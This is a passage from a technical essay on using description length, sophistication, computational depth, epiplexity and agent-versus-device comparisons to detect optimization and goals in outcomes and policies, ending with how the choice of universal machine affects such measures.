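| D, best low-autocorrelation string | Low autocorrelation | 997 | 600 | About 400 |
| E, best state of the magnet | Low energy with the given couplings | 999 | 0 | About 1,000 |
| String with 100 ones | Few ones | 535 | 526 | About 10 |

The requirement does raise the value for D and E. The list of everything that short programs can output no longer qualifies as a model, because most of its members do badly under the goal. For E, the only acceptable models are E alone, E together with its mirror image, or a distribution over those two, so the model must contain nearly all of E's 1,000 bits.

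But A scores just as high as E, although nothing was aiming at A and the observer invented its goal afterwards. B, the best possible string for its goal, scores much lower than A. The string with 100 ones has 535 bits of optimization power but a sophistication of only about 10 bits, because stating the goal and the level of success already gives an adequate model.

The difference b − d(x) is the part of the optimization power that must be information shared between the outcome and the objective. An observer can create such information by copying the outcome into the objective, as with A. Fixing the objective beforehand prevents this, but then b alone measures the evidence against chance, and calculating the sophistication adds nothing to that evidence.

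## Measures limited in computing time or detail

Sophistication stays low for feasible outcomes because its models can run for any length of time. Aaronson proposed fixing this by limiting that time. Another fix is to blur the outcome before measuring it, so that the description covers only its large-scale features.

### Computational depth

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. For small t, K^t(x) is close to the length of x, because printing a stored copy is fast. As t grows, shorter but slower programs qualify, and K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x). According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Kolmogorov suggested studying how program length depends on the time allowed.

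In *Computational Depth* (2006), Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues proposed using gaps of this kind to measure the nonrandom information in a string. The *computational depth* of x at time limit t is

K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of bits that unlimited computing time would save. Logical depth comes from the same curve. For logical depth we fix a number of bits and read off a time, and for computational depth we fix a time and read off a number of bits. Antunes, Matos and colleagues (2009), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, worked out the quantitative relation between the two.

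The result depends on the limit. If D has no shortcut, as the earlier figures assume, its depth is 620 bits at a limit of a billion steps, 300 bits at 2^500 steps and zero at 2^800. The other five strings have almost no depth at a billion steps, because each has a fast program about as short as any that produces it. But at a limit of 10,000 steps, C would also have a depth of about 620 bits, even though it takes only ordinary arithmetic to produce, because our simple method for the digits of π takes about a million steps.

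Like logical depth, computational depth does not separate a search from any other long calculation, such as a run of Bennett's cellular automaton. Its link to optimization is closer when the observer also has the problem. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) gives a fast method for satisfying any logical formula that has a solution of very low depth relative to the formula. The depth has to be relative because a random-looking solution is shallow on its own. If no fast method can solve a family of formulas, their solutions must therefore be deep relative to the formulas, as E seems to be relative to its couplings. The paper also shows, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that no efficient process can increase a string's depth, a result that resembles Bennett's slow-growth law.

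An observer can follow the curve only as far as their computing time allows, and has to guess whether it would fall further. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) proves that under certain prior distributions over strings, another drop becomes exponentially less likely as the stretch without progress grows. D would be an exception, because on our figures its curve stays flat from about 1,000 steps to about 2^180. An observer who relied on this result would stop before the drop and take D for noise.

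### The coffee automaton

*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed state with local averages before we measure it. Aaronson and colleagues tried this on a simulated cup of coffee, in the same paper that explains why sophistication never becomes large for such systems. They call the description length of the blurred state its *apparent complexity*. In effect, they fix the model in advance as the set of all states that look the same after blurring, instead of searching for the best model. They admit that the choice of blur seems arbitrary but argue that physics suggests a natural one, because particles interact with their neighbors and large features are easier to observe than small ones.

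The cup is a square grid with n cells on each side. A 1 stands for cream and a 0 for coffee, and the cream starts in the top half. In the interacting version, each step swaps two adjacent cells with different contents. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and at every step each particle moves one cell in a random direction.

Aaronson and colleagues blurred each state by replacing every cell with the average over a small square centered on it. They sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip, a common file-compression program. They took the compressed file size as the apparent complexity, and used the compressed size of the unblurred grid to estimate entropy.

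In both versions, the entropy estimate kept rising until it reached a maximum proportional to the number of cells, n^2, where n is the side length of the grid. The apparent complexity rose and then fell. Its peak was proportional to n, and the time to reach it was proportional to n^2. Other compressors gave similar curves.

At least part of the peak came from using only three levels. Where cream shades smoothly into coffee, some row of the blurred picture lies on the border between two levels. Tiny fluctuations then push its cells to one side or the other at random, and gzip has to record the pattern. To correct this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven levels, and if a cell was one level away from the most common level in its row, they changed it to that level. This removed the peak in the non-interacting cup but not in the interacting one, which they took as evidence that the interacting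 cup might really become complex.

For the non-interacting cup they also had a proof that the complexity stays low. If the edges of the grid wrap around, the expected amount of cream in a block depends only on its row and the time. When the blocks are large enough, chance deviations are almost certainly too small to move any block by more than one level. After the correction, a program can calculate the whole blurred picture from n and t, so its description takes at most

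log2 n + log2 t + O(1) bits.

For n = 100 and 10,000 steps, this is about 20 bits plus the constant. However, with ten shades of gray and n = 100, the proof requires blocks much wider than 54 cells, which is already more than half the grid's width. The proof therefore applies to cups far larger than the 100-by-100 ones shown in the paper.

The interacting cup's peak was misleading too. Aaronson and colleagues have since acknowledged an error, because apparent complexity does not become large in that cup either. This follows from a 2009 result by Thomas Liggett on particles that move at random but can't share a cell. Aaronson still considers the general method sound. But even the corrected measurement showed structure that the theory rules out for large cups, so a peak in compressed file size is weak evidence of structure until someone has checked what causes it.

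Nothing in either cup ranks states or steers toward one, so the measured rise and fall happened without an objective. Even a genuine peak would not have been evidence of an objective. No cup in the experiment had something arranging the cream on purpose, and such a cup would not necessarily have higher apparent complexity. For example, a device that kept the cream in the top half would hold the apparent complexity at its low starting value.

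Blurring can also remove the detail that an optimizer worked on. Suppose we divide each test string into ten blocks of 100 bits and label each block mostly zeros, mixed or mostly ones. B becomes ten blocks of mostly ones. A, C, E and F almost certainly become ten mixed blocks, and D very probably does too. D's low energy depends on how individual bits line up when the string is shifted, and block averages do not preserve that. An observer who knew the objective could choose a blur that kept the relevant features, but the score would then depend on a guess about the objective.

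### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way of adding a time limit to sophistication fails, because it gives every string a sophistication close to zero. A short program can run its input as another program, stop after t steps and print 0 if there is no result by then. This program halts on every input, as a model must. For any string x, its input can be the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The input then contains the whole description of x, so the same short program can serve as the model for every string.

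Their own measure, *epiplexity*, avoids this by requiring more of the model. It applies to a random source X, usually a whole dataset, instead of a single string. A model is a program P that can, within a time limit T, both draw samples from a probability distribution and calculate the probability of any given outcome. The timed interpreter can produce samples quickly from random bits, but to calculate the probability of an outcome, it would apparently have to try a vast number of inputs.

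Let P* be the program that minimizes the total description length,

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the source. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the second term at that minimum is the *time-bounded entropy*. The two terms are meant to separate the structure an observer can learn in time T from what still looks random. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program describes their distribution, and so does a source that only repeats a simple pattern.

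Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. The simpler of their two estimates uses the training loss, which at each step is the number of bits the network needs to encode the next piece of data before learning from it. They add up how far each loss exceeds the final loss, which gives the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because it falls at once. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long period.

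This estimate is not a strict bound, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The more rigorous method trains a "student" network on examples generated by a "teacher" network. Each example adds the number of bits by which the student's predictions fall short of the teacher's, and the total is the length of an actual code for the student. This method usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither gives a quick-to-compute signal for each batch of training data.

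### What the epiplexity estimates show

Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, records of online chess games and small grayscale images. They estimated the epiplexity of 5 billion tokens (single characters or pixels) from each source. With a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 percent of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

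For larger datasets they used published *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to the performance of many networks. Suppose a very large network's loss after D tokens exceeds its lowest possible value by (D0/D)^β, where D0 and β are constants for the type of data. The area under the curve above its final level is then

β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1 − β).

As computing power grows, the estimate approaches this value, where D is the dataset size. For a trillion tokens, their constants give these limits, converted to bits.

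| Data | Epiplexity in billions of bits | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Video, as learned patches | 7.5 | 0.5% |
| Images, as learned patches | 14 | 0.3% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 0.2% |

People write text for a purpose, but this ranking does not show that purpose raises epiplexity, because the sources also differ in subject matter, vocabulary and the amount of noise in each token.

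Cellular automata give a better-controlled comparison, because the programs that generate the data are almost identical. The network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, it soon predicted perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 it learned nothing, and the entropy was as high as possible. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a network can learn to recognize them. Rule 54 has no objective, so high epiplexity is not evidence of an objective.

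The score also depends on the observer's computing power. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Beyond a certain budget, working through 16 intermediate stages became worthwhile compared with jumping to the final row, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the network had probably learned the simple rule, so it didn't need a catalog of patterns.

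Optimization can create high epiplexity in a similar way. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores what it learned in tens of millions of parameters, although the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. A short program could find the best move by examining every line of play, but an observer without enough time for that needs a much longer description of good play. The same would probably hold for a source that draws a new table of couplings each time and prints it with its best arrangement, as in E, because a model without time for an exhaustive search would have to rely on learned rules of thumb.

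In one chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues wrote out the same games in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. Putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity when there was enough computing power, because the network had to work out how the game could have reached that position. Networks trained on that version were also better at judging which side was ahead in new positions. The players had been trying equally hard to win in both datasets, so the difference came entirely from the order of the text.

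Epiplexity depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a source with a goal from one without if both give the outcomes the same probabilities. A program that only looked up moves in a table would score the same as the players if it reproduced their moves with exactly the right probabilities.

Whether goals usually make a difference is an empirical question, and none of these experiments compares an optimized source with an equally structured one that has no goal. Such a test could use chess games between players who try to win, and games in which players pick legal moves by a fixed but arbitrary rule that is about as hard to learn as good play. Random legal moves would not be a fair comparison, because a network would have to learn only the rules of chess to predict them as well as possible, and a lower score would therefore reflect missing structure rather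 than the lack of a goal.

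## Comparing a goal-seeking description with a plain one

A single outcome gives few clues to the process behind it, but a record of many choices gives more because it shows how a system responds to different situations. At each step the system receives an input and responds with an action. Its *policy* is the rule that determines the action, or the probability of each action, from everything that has happened so far.

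The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Description length turns his idea into a test:

1. Choose a goal and work out what a system pursuing it would do at each step.
2. Count the bits needed to state the goal, and add the bits needed to record the actual choices given those predictions. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a wrong one costs a lot.
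3. Do the same for a plain mechanism, such as "turn right at a wall", which links inputs to actions without mentioning a goal.
4. Subtract one total from the other. Under the 2^-L prior, each bit by which the goal-seeking description is shorter doubles the odds in its favor.

Counting the goal's length rules out goals made up to fit the record, as it did for single outcomes.

### Agents and devices

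Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, carried out this comparison with Bayes' theorem. What they call a *device* maps inputs directly to actions. An *agent* acts to maximize a *utility function*, an objective that assigns a number to each result. If both kinds of system have a prior probability of one half, then

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the recorded choices averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average for devices. The length of the goal-seeking description is −log2 M_g, which includes the bits needed to specify the goal. For example, specifying one of four equally likely goals takes 2 bits.

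They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and what was directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. The description lengths, converted to bits, were as follows.

| Behavior | As a device | As an agent |
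|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 121 | 104 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 29 | 66 |
| Changing to another balloon midway | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the agent description was still about 17 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of nearly 100,000 to one in its favor. A goal-seeker can therefore be inefficient and still pass the test. The wall-follower clearly failed, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the result shows only that it wasn't heading for a balloon.

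The random moves expose a gap in the method. Listing 100 moves at two bits each takes 200 bits, which is less than either description needs. But the formula allows only two explanations, so it still gives a 92 percent probability that the system is a device. Adding chance as a third explanation would fix this.

A system can look like an agent without doing any planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description. The short description is useful only to an observer who can work out which moves are good.

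The comparison depends on how each description accounts for planning. If any program can count as a device, one such program is an interpreter that reads a goal and does the planning itself. Putting an agent's goal after this interpreter turns the agent into a device, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the interpreter's length, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for running time as well as length. But if agents' planning still carries no penalty, almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of an agent's utility function twice.

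### Three controllers with the same record

A small example shows how much depends on this accounting. Every minute, a controller reads the temperature of a room as one of 64 levels and turns a heater on or off. There are three controllers:

- The thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees.
- The lookup table stores "on" or "off" for each reading. Its maker set the 40 most common readings to match the thermostat and filled in the other 24 by tossing a coin.
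- The planner has the goal of keeping the room close to 20 degrees. It receives a description of the room's equipment and calculates the effect of each choice.

In the first room, the planner's best choice always matches the thermostat's choice. For 1,000 minutes only the 40 common readings occur, so all three controllers produce the same record. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a table of the 40 readings takes 50 bits, the thermostat's rule takes 30, and the planner takes 170, of which 20 state the goal and 150 encode the planning.

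Any test that uses only the record must classify all three controllers the same way. The 30-bit rule is the shortest description, so the test classifies them as plain mechanisms, which is wrong for the planner. If planning adds no bits, as for agents in the grid world, the goal-seeking description shrinks to 20 bits, 10 fewer than the rule. The test then classifies even the lookup table as an agent, with odds of about 1,000 to one. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artifact that we can usefully describe as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case for the same reason, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

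Another million minutes with the same 40 readings would not help tell the controllers apart, because all the descriptions already predict every choice. A cold spell that brings the other 24 readings would almost certainly distinguish the table from the other two controllers, since its coin-toss entries have only one chance in 2^24, or about 17 million, of matching them on all 24.

The observer has to change the room to tell the thermostat from the planner. The radiator might warm up slowly in one new room, and the switch might run a cooler instead of a heater in another. The thermostat keeps following its 30-bit rule even if the room freezes, so a description of it as seeking 20 degrees needs more and more corrections. The planner adapts, and if matching its behavior takes a different 30-bit rule in each room, its record has these description lengths.

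| Rooms observed | A separate rule for each room | Goal and planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 170 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 |
| 6 | 180 | 170 |
| 20 | 600 | 170 |

From the sixth room onward, the goal-seeking description is shorter, even with its 170-bit planner included. An observer who counts every program as a plain mechanism would count the planner as one too, and would find no difference between the two kinds of description. That observer could still learn that the shortest known program for the behavior contains a goal and a search. This doesn't prove that the controller is searching now, because someone could have worked out the rules for all 20 rooms in advance and stored them. Observing the controller in a 21st room would test that possibility.

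### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, compares a policy with other policies instead of with devices. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out several versions of her measure. In one of them, the score of a policy π is the largest value, over all choices of U and M, of

−log2 P(V(π′) ≥ V(π)) − K(U, M).

U is a utility function, and M is a universal machine used to represent beliefs about the environment. Under these beliefs, shorter programs for M are more probable. V(π) is the expected utility of the policy π under the same beliefs. The random policy π′ comes from running coin tosses as a program, so simple policies are more likely than complex ones.

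The first term is the optimization power of π, measured against random policies. The second term subtracts the description length of the goal and the beliefs, much as the bound for a single outcome subtracts K(f) from b. A goal made up to reward exactly what π does therefore scores about zero.

Kosoy slightly prefers a version whose first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. She can prove more about this version, but she lists as an open problem whether the two always agree up to a constant.

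The interpreter argument does not cap every score at a constant, because it would need a program that can always calculate the best policy from U and M. No such program exists, since the beliefs cover every possible program for the environment. Kosoy's preferred score is therefore infinite for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans with such beliefs. But for any policy that a program can carry out, the score is at most about the policy's own complexity. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

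Under this upper limit, our planner could score at most about 170 bits, plus a constant, even if it controlled every room perfectly. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that explicit optimization algorithms are short programs, so some very agentic systems may have low scores. One remedy is to count running time toward a policy's complexity on a logarithmic scale, so that searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much as storing n bits. A short program that searches for a long time would then count as complex.

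A long program is not enough for a high score either. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that a lookup table filled by coin tosses is usually incompressible. Kosoy expects most such policies to have little agency, but this is still a conjecture.

### Utility as code length

To use a goal in a description, we need to turn it into predictions. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gives a general way to do this. For a utility function u, define the probability of each outcome x as

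P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal code for this distribution then gives x a length of

−log2 P(x) = log2 Z − αu(x).

The first part is the same for every outcome, so raising the expected utility by one unit shortens the expected code by α bits. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length in this code. This result requires Z to be finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outcomes and no infinite utilities. Otherwise we can only compare code lengths with one another.

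If the outcome is a string of 1,000 coin tosses and the utility is the number of heads, with α = 1, then Z is 3^1000 and a string with h heads has a code length of about 1,585 − h bits. All heads takes 585 bits, an even split takes 1,085 and all tails takes 1,585. Listing the tosses takes 1,000 bits, so describing the string by the goal of getting heads is shorter only if there are more than about 585 heads.

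Wentworth also splits the expected code length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and the extra bits needed because their distribution differs from the target distribution P. An optimizer can reduce the total by making outcomes more predictable or by bringing their distribution closer to P. Matt MacDermott, who studies causal models of agents, notes that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of behavior has an almost identical term.

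One reader thought the result proved too little. If someone dislikes a random quarter of 2^100 states and is equally happy with the rest, getting what they want shortens the description of the state by only 0.42 bits. Wentworth replied that the reduction should be this small, because hitting such a large target takes very little optimization. The optimization power in this case is also log2(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

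The result alone can't detect optimizers, because it holds for every utility function, however contrived, and doesn't count the length of u. Testing for an optimizer requires adding that length and comparing the total with the lengths of other descriptions. It also requires choosing α. A large α gives the best outcomes very short codes but gives failures long ones.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

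MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, choose this number by seeing which value predicts the behavior best. For each level of success at a goal, they take the most random policy that achieves that level, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. For a single choice, this policy gives action a a probability proportional to 2^(β × expected utility of a). A β of zero means random action, and a very large β means near-perfect pursuit of the goal. The score is the largest value, over all β, of

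the average of [log2 P_β(action) − log2(1/number of actions)],

added up over all the choices. It is the number of bits that the goal saves compared with predicting random actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model predicts that the mouse will go toward the cheese with 80 percent probability. Encoding each choice takes 0.72 bits on average with this model and 1 bit with random prediction, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score the maximum of 1 bit, as would a mouse that always avoided it, because β can be negative.

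If the observer does not know the goal, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues limit what that function may refer to, for example to the positions of objects, rather than penalizing its complexity. If it could refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy could score the maximum. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

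They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where wind sometimes blows the agent toward a cliff. In one experiment, they made a growing share of an optimal policy's moves random. The score fell toward zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. In another, they enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did. The measure can therefore detect that a policy has a goal but identify the wrong one.

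The measure compares a goal only with random action, which seriously limits its use for our purpose. In the first room, the thermostat, the lookup table and the planner would all get the same high score, since a goal of 20 degrees predicts each of them far better than chance does. The measure includes no check on whether a 30-bit rule would predict them equally well. The score also depends on which situations arise. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can score very differently if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

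Later work tries to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues developed for language models. It measures a model's abilities in controlled tasks, calculates the best performance those abilities allow, and then checks how fully the model uses them in a larger task. This could keep an observer from concluding that a model lacks a goal when it only lacks the ability to reach it, but the observer has to know the task in advance.

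### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. In one of their variations on the mouse example, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of seeking it as any other. A cheese-seeker and an aimless mouse then look the same, and both have a maximum-entropy score of zero. A defender of the score can accept this, because MacDermott and colleagues present it as the evidence that certain variables provide, and say that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goals. Putting cheese in the grid would distinguish the two mice.

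A harder problem is how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and we can always add another condition. Description length gives a partial answer, since each extra condition adds bits and is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough to save more bits than it adds. When two goals predict the same choices, the observer can't tell which is right, but doesn't need to know that to conclude that some goal is at work. Orseau and colleagues' formula adds up the probabilities for all the goals without choosing one.

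Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other's choices, so that each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The amount of calculation then grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a strong practical objection to using such measures on AI systems that interact with people and with one another, but it does not show that the measures are subjective.

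They argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter either, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows only that one way of reading the weights failed. A behavioral test, which would run the networks on new examples, might still have revealed the difference.

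Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue it. Each condition, they argue, requires the observer to make a choice, such as whether to count a stick in someone's hand as part of the person. They call the set of these choices a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior.

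A goal can be consistent with a system's behavior without giving a shorter description of it. The last example is the easiest to answer, because if every result has the same utility, the maximum-entropy model predicts random actions and saves no bits. As Orseau and colleagues note, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. For the broken thermostat, "always choose 20" is at least as short a description as any goal.

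The verdict still depends on the frame, but some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. The triangle that changed balloons illustrates how this could work. When Orseau and colleagues considered only agents with a fixed goal, the device description was shorter, at 93 bits to the agent description's 133. When they also allowed agents to change goals, the agent description took only 44 bits. This was the shortest description of all, so the observer had a reason to prefer the frame that allowed changes. Describing the triangle as a device with a longer memory might take even fewer bits. The verdict therefore always depends on which descriptions someone has tried, and a lead of a few bits, as with the thermostat, reflects the observer's choices more than the system.

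Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, without assuming that any agent has a goal. A defender of the measures has no reason to object, because simulations can supply the kind of new environments that distinguished the planner from the thermostat.

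## The choice of universal machine

The description lengths used for the test strings assume certain program lengths, such as 100 bits for B and 400 for C and D, which depend on the universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine shifts K(x) by at most a constant, but that constant can exceed the deficiency we want to measure when the outcome is only 1,000 bits long.

### A machine built around one string

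Take any universal machine U and build a second machine, U′, with two rules:

- If a program begins with 0, run the rest of it on U.
- If a program begins with 1, print A and halt.

U′ can do everything that U can, with programs one bit longer. But on U′, A, the record of fair tosses, has a complexity of 1 bit and a deficiency of 999, more than B has on U. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a translator from U′ to U has to contain A, so the constant for this pair of machines is about 1,000 bits.

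Rigging the machine can also hide a pattern. Suppose a third machine prints any 1,000 bits that follow a 1, and runs an ordinary program only if 900 zeros precede it. B's 100-bit program then grows to 1,000 bits and C's 400-bit program to 1,300, while a 1,001-bit program can print any of the strings directly. All six test strings therefore have a deficiency of about zero.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually prove only statements that hold on every universal machine. No verdict on a single 1,000-bit string can meet that standard, because the string will have a deficiency of 999 on one machine and none on another.

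### How large the constant is in practice

Nobody would choose U′ without having seen A. It matters more how far apart two machines chosen in good faith can be. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several estimates of this difference. Kolmogorov doubted that the choice could be made non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Levin thought that careful design could reduce the difference to tens of bits, and in 1977 he proposed a design that apparently nobody has used since.

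Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful. Translating between languages requires an interpreter, and even on 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language like Pascal took up several kilobytes. This suggests a constant of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

Small differences matter because each extra bit of deficiency halves the bound on false alarms. If the deficiency differs by 100 bits between two machines, their bounds differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The three mathematicians see no practical hope of making one complexity function the formal standard for statistical proof in court.

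If the constant is 300 bits, B's deficiency of 900 bits on one machine guarantees at least 600 on the other, and C's 600 guarantees at least 300. If the constant is 10,000 bits, a 1,000-bit string's deficiency on one machine guarantees nothing about its deficiency on the other. These are worst-case limits, though, and the machines probably differ little on B, since practically every programming language has a short way to repeat a character.

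### Longer records

The deficiency of a regular outcome grows with the length of the record, while the constant stays the same. If a 400-bit program calculates π, the first million binary digits have a deficiency of about 999,600 bits, and subtracting a constant of 100,000 bits would still leave about 899,600.

Repeated observations help in the same way with weak regularities. If a coin lands heads 65 percent of the time, exploiting that bias saves about 66 bits per 1,000 tosses, too few to outweigh a constant of 300 bits. Describing a hundred such records together saves about 6,600 bits, and the constant is added only once. Repetition can't help when an outcome occurs only once and has a fixed size.

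It also matters whether we choose the machine before or after the sequence is fixed. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per bit on the two machines converge. But if we fix the sequence first, its complexities on two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount, because one machine can have the whole sequence built in, even if it is a million bits of noise.

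Switching between universal machines can change description lengths by more than a constant. In an example from Bédard, the machine accepts a program only as a row of ones whose length is the program's number. A program that normally takes 400 bits could then need up to about 2^400 ones. The invariance theorem therefore requires that a machine, besides being able to run every program, can use any other machine's programs by adding a fixed number of bits to each.

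Logical depth changes with the machine too, but the running time usually changes only modestly. If an interpreter spends 100 steps on each step of the program it simulates, D's 2^200 steps become about 2^207. A primitive machine with a single tape might roughly square the time, but D would still be out of reach at 2^400 steps, while B would take about a million. (The theory also permits machines that idle for ages before each step, which we have to exclude.)

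The significance of the depth is less stable, because it is a number of bits and changes with the machine, as K does. On a machine that stores D the way U′ stores A, D is shallow, since a one-bit program prints it at once. Such a machine exists mathematically, but nobody can build it without knowing D.

### Three objections to sophistication

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue in *The problem of Sophistication* that a measure of structure has to be as independent of the machine as K, or it is just an arbitrary function of the data. They find serious problems in every published version of sophistication.

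Some versions of sophistication take the shortest program for x, which begins with the number of a model, and count the bits used for that number. But a universal machine can number its models wastefully. In one example, the machine selects model i by reading 2^i zeros, so selecting model 50 takes about 10^15 bits, or 140 terabytes. This adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, because a program can select an efficient universal machine as its model and continue in that machine's language. The same method doesn't work for sophistication, because a universal model would absorb all the structure. The definition based on K(S) avoids the problem by measuring the shortest description of a model instead of its number.

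The next objection concerns models that are almost universal. *Meaningful Information* and most other treatments exclude universal models by requiring a model to halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues satisfy this requirement with an interpreter that stops after a set time, like the one Finzi and colleagues describe. Its time limit is given by the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows extremely fast, so this model describes any ordinary string almost as briefly as K does. On some machines its own description is so short that it is always the model selected. The sophistication of every ordinary string is then the same small constant, and only information that would take longer than the life of the universe to decompress could raise it. This result agrees with the earlier argument that every feasible outcome has low sophistication.

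The last objection is that on other machines the opposite happens, and the winning model is always the string alone. We can build such a machine from an ordinary one:

- A program that begins with 0 runs as usual, but may output only a single string.
- A program that begins with 1 must continue with 50 zeros, and may then output anything, including the lists that serve as models.

A single string now takes 1 extra bit to describe, and a longer list takes 51. The earlier example string, with 100 ones among 1,000 bits, has these two-part descriptions.

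| Model | Total bits on the ordinary machine | Total bits on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 1,000 | 1,051 |
| Strings with 100 ones | 474 | 525 |
| The string alone | 474 | 475 |

Suppose the slack is 20 bits. On the ordinary machine, the model that states only the number of ones qualifies, so the sophistication is 10 bits. On the new machine, the limit is 495 bits and the string alone is the only model that qualifies, so the sophistication is 475 bits. No description has grown by more than 51 bits, yet the sophistication has risen by 465. For A, the fair tosses, the sophistication rises from about zero to about 1,001 bits.

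K can't jump like this because it is the smallest of many lengths, and if none of them changes by more than 51 bits, neither does K. Sophistication can jump because it is the size of whichever model passes a threshold. Models ranging from 10 to 474 bits have the same total, so a small change determines which of them pass.

More slack would allow the simple model again, but a machine that requires more zeros would exclude it again. Coarse sophistication, which minimizes the sum of the slack and the model's size, works better here. In the example it rises from 10 bits to 111, because the simple model now takes 61 bits and needs a slack of 50. Coarse sophistication still doesn't solve the problem of the almost universal model.

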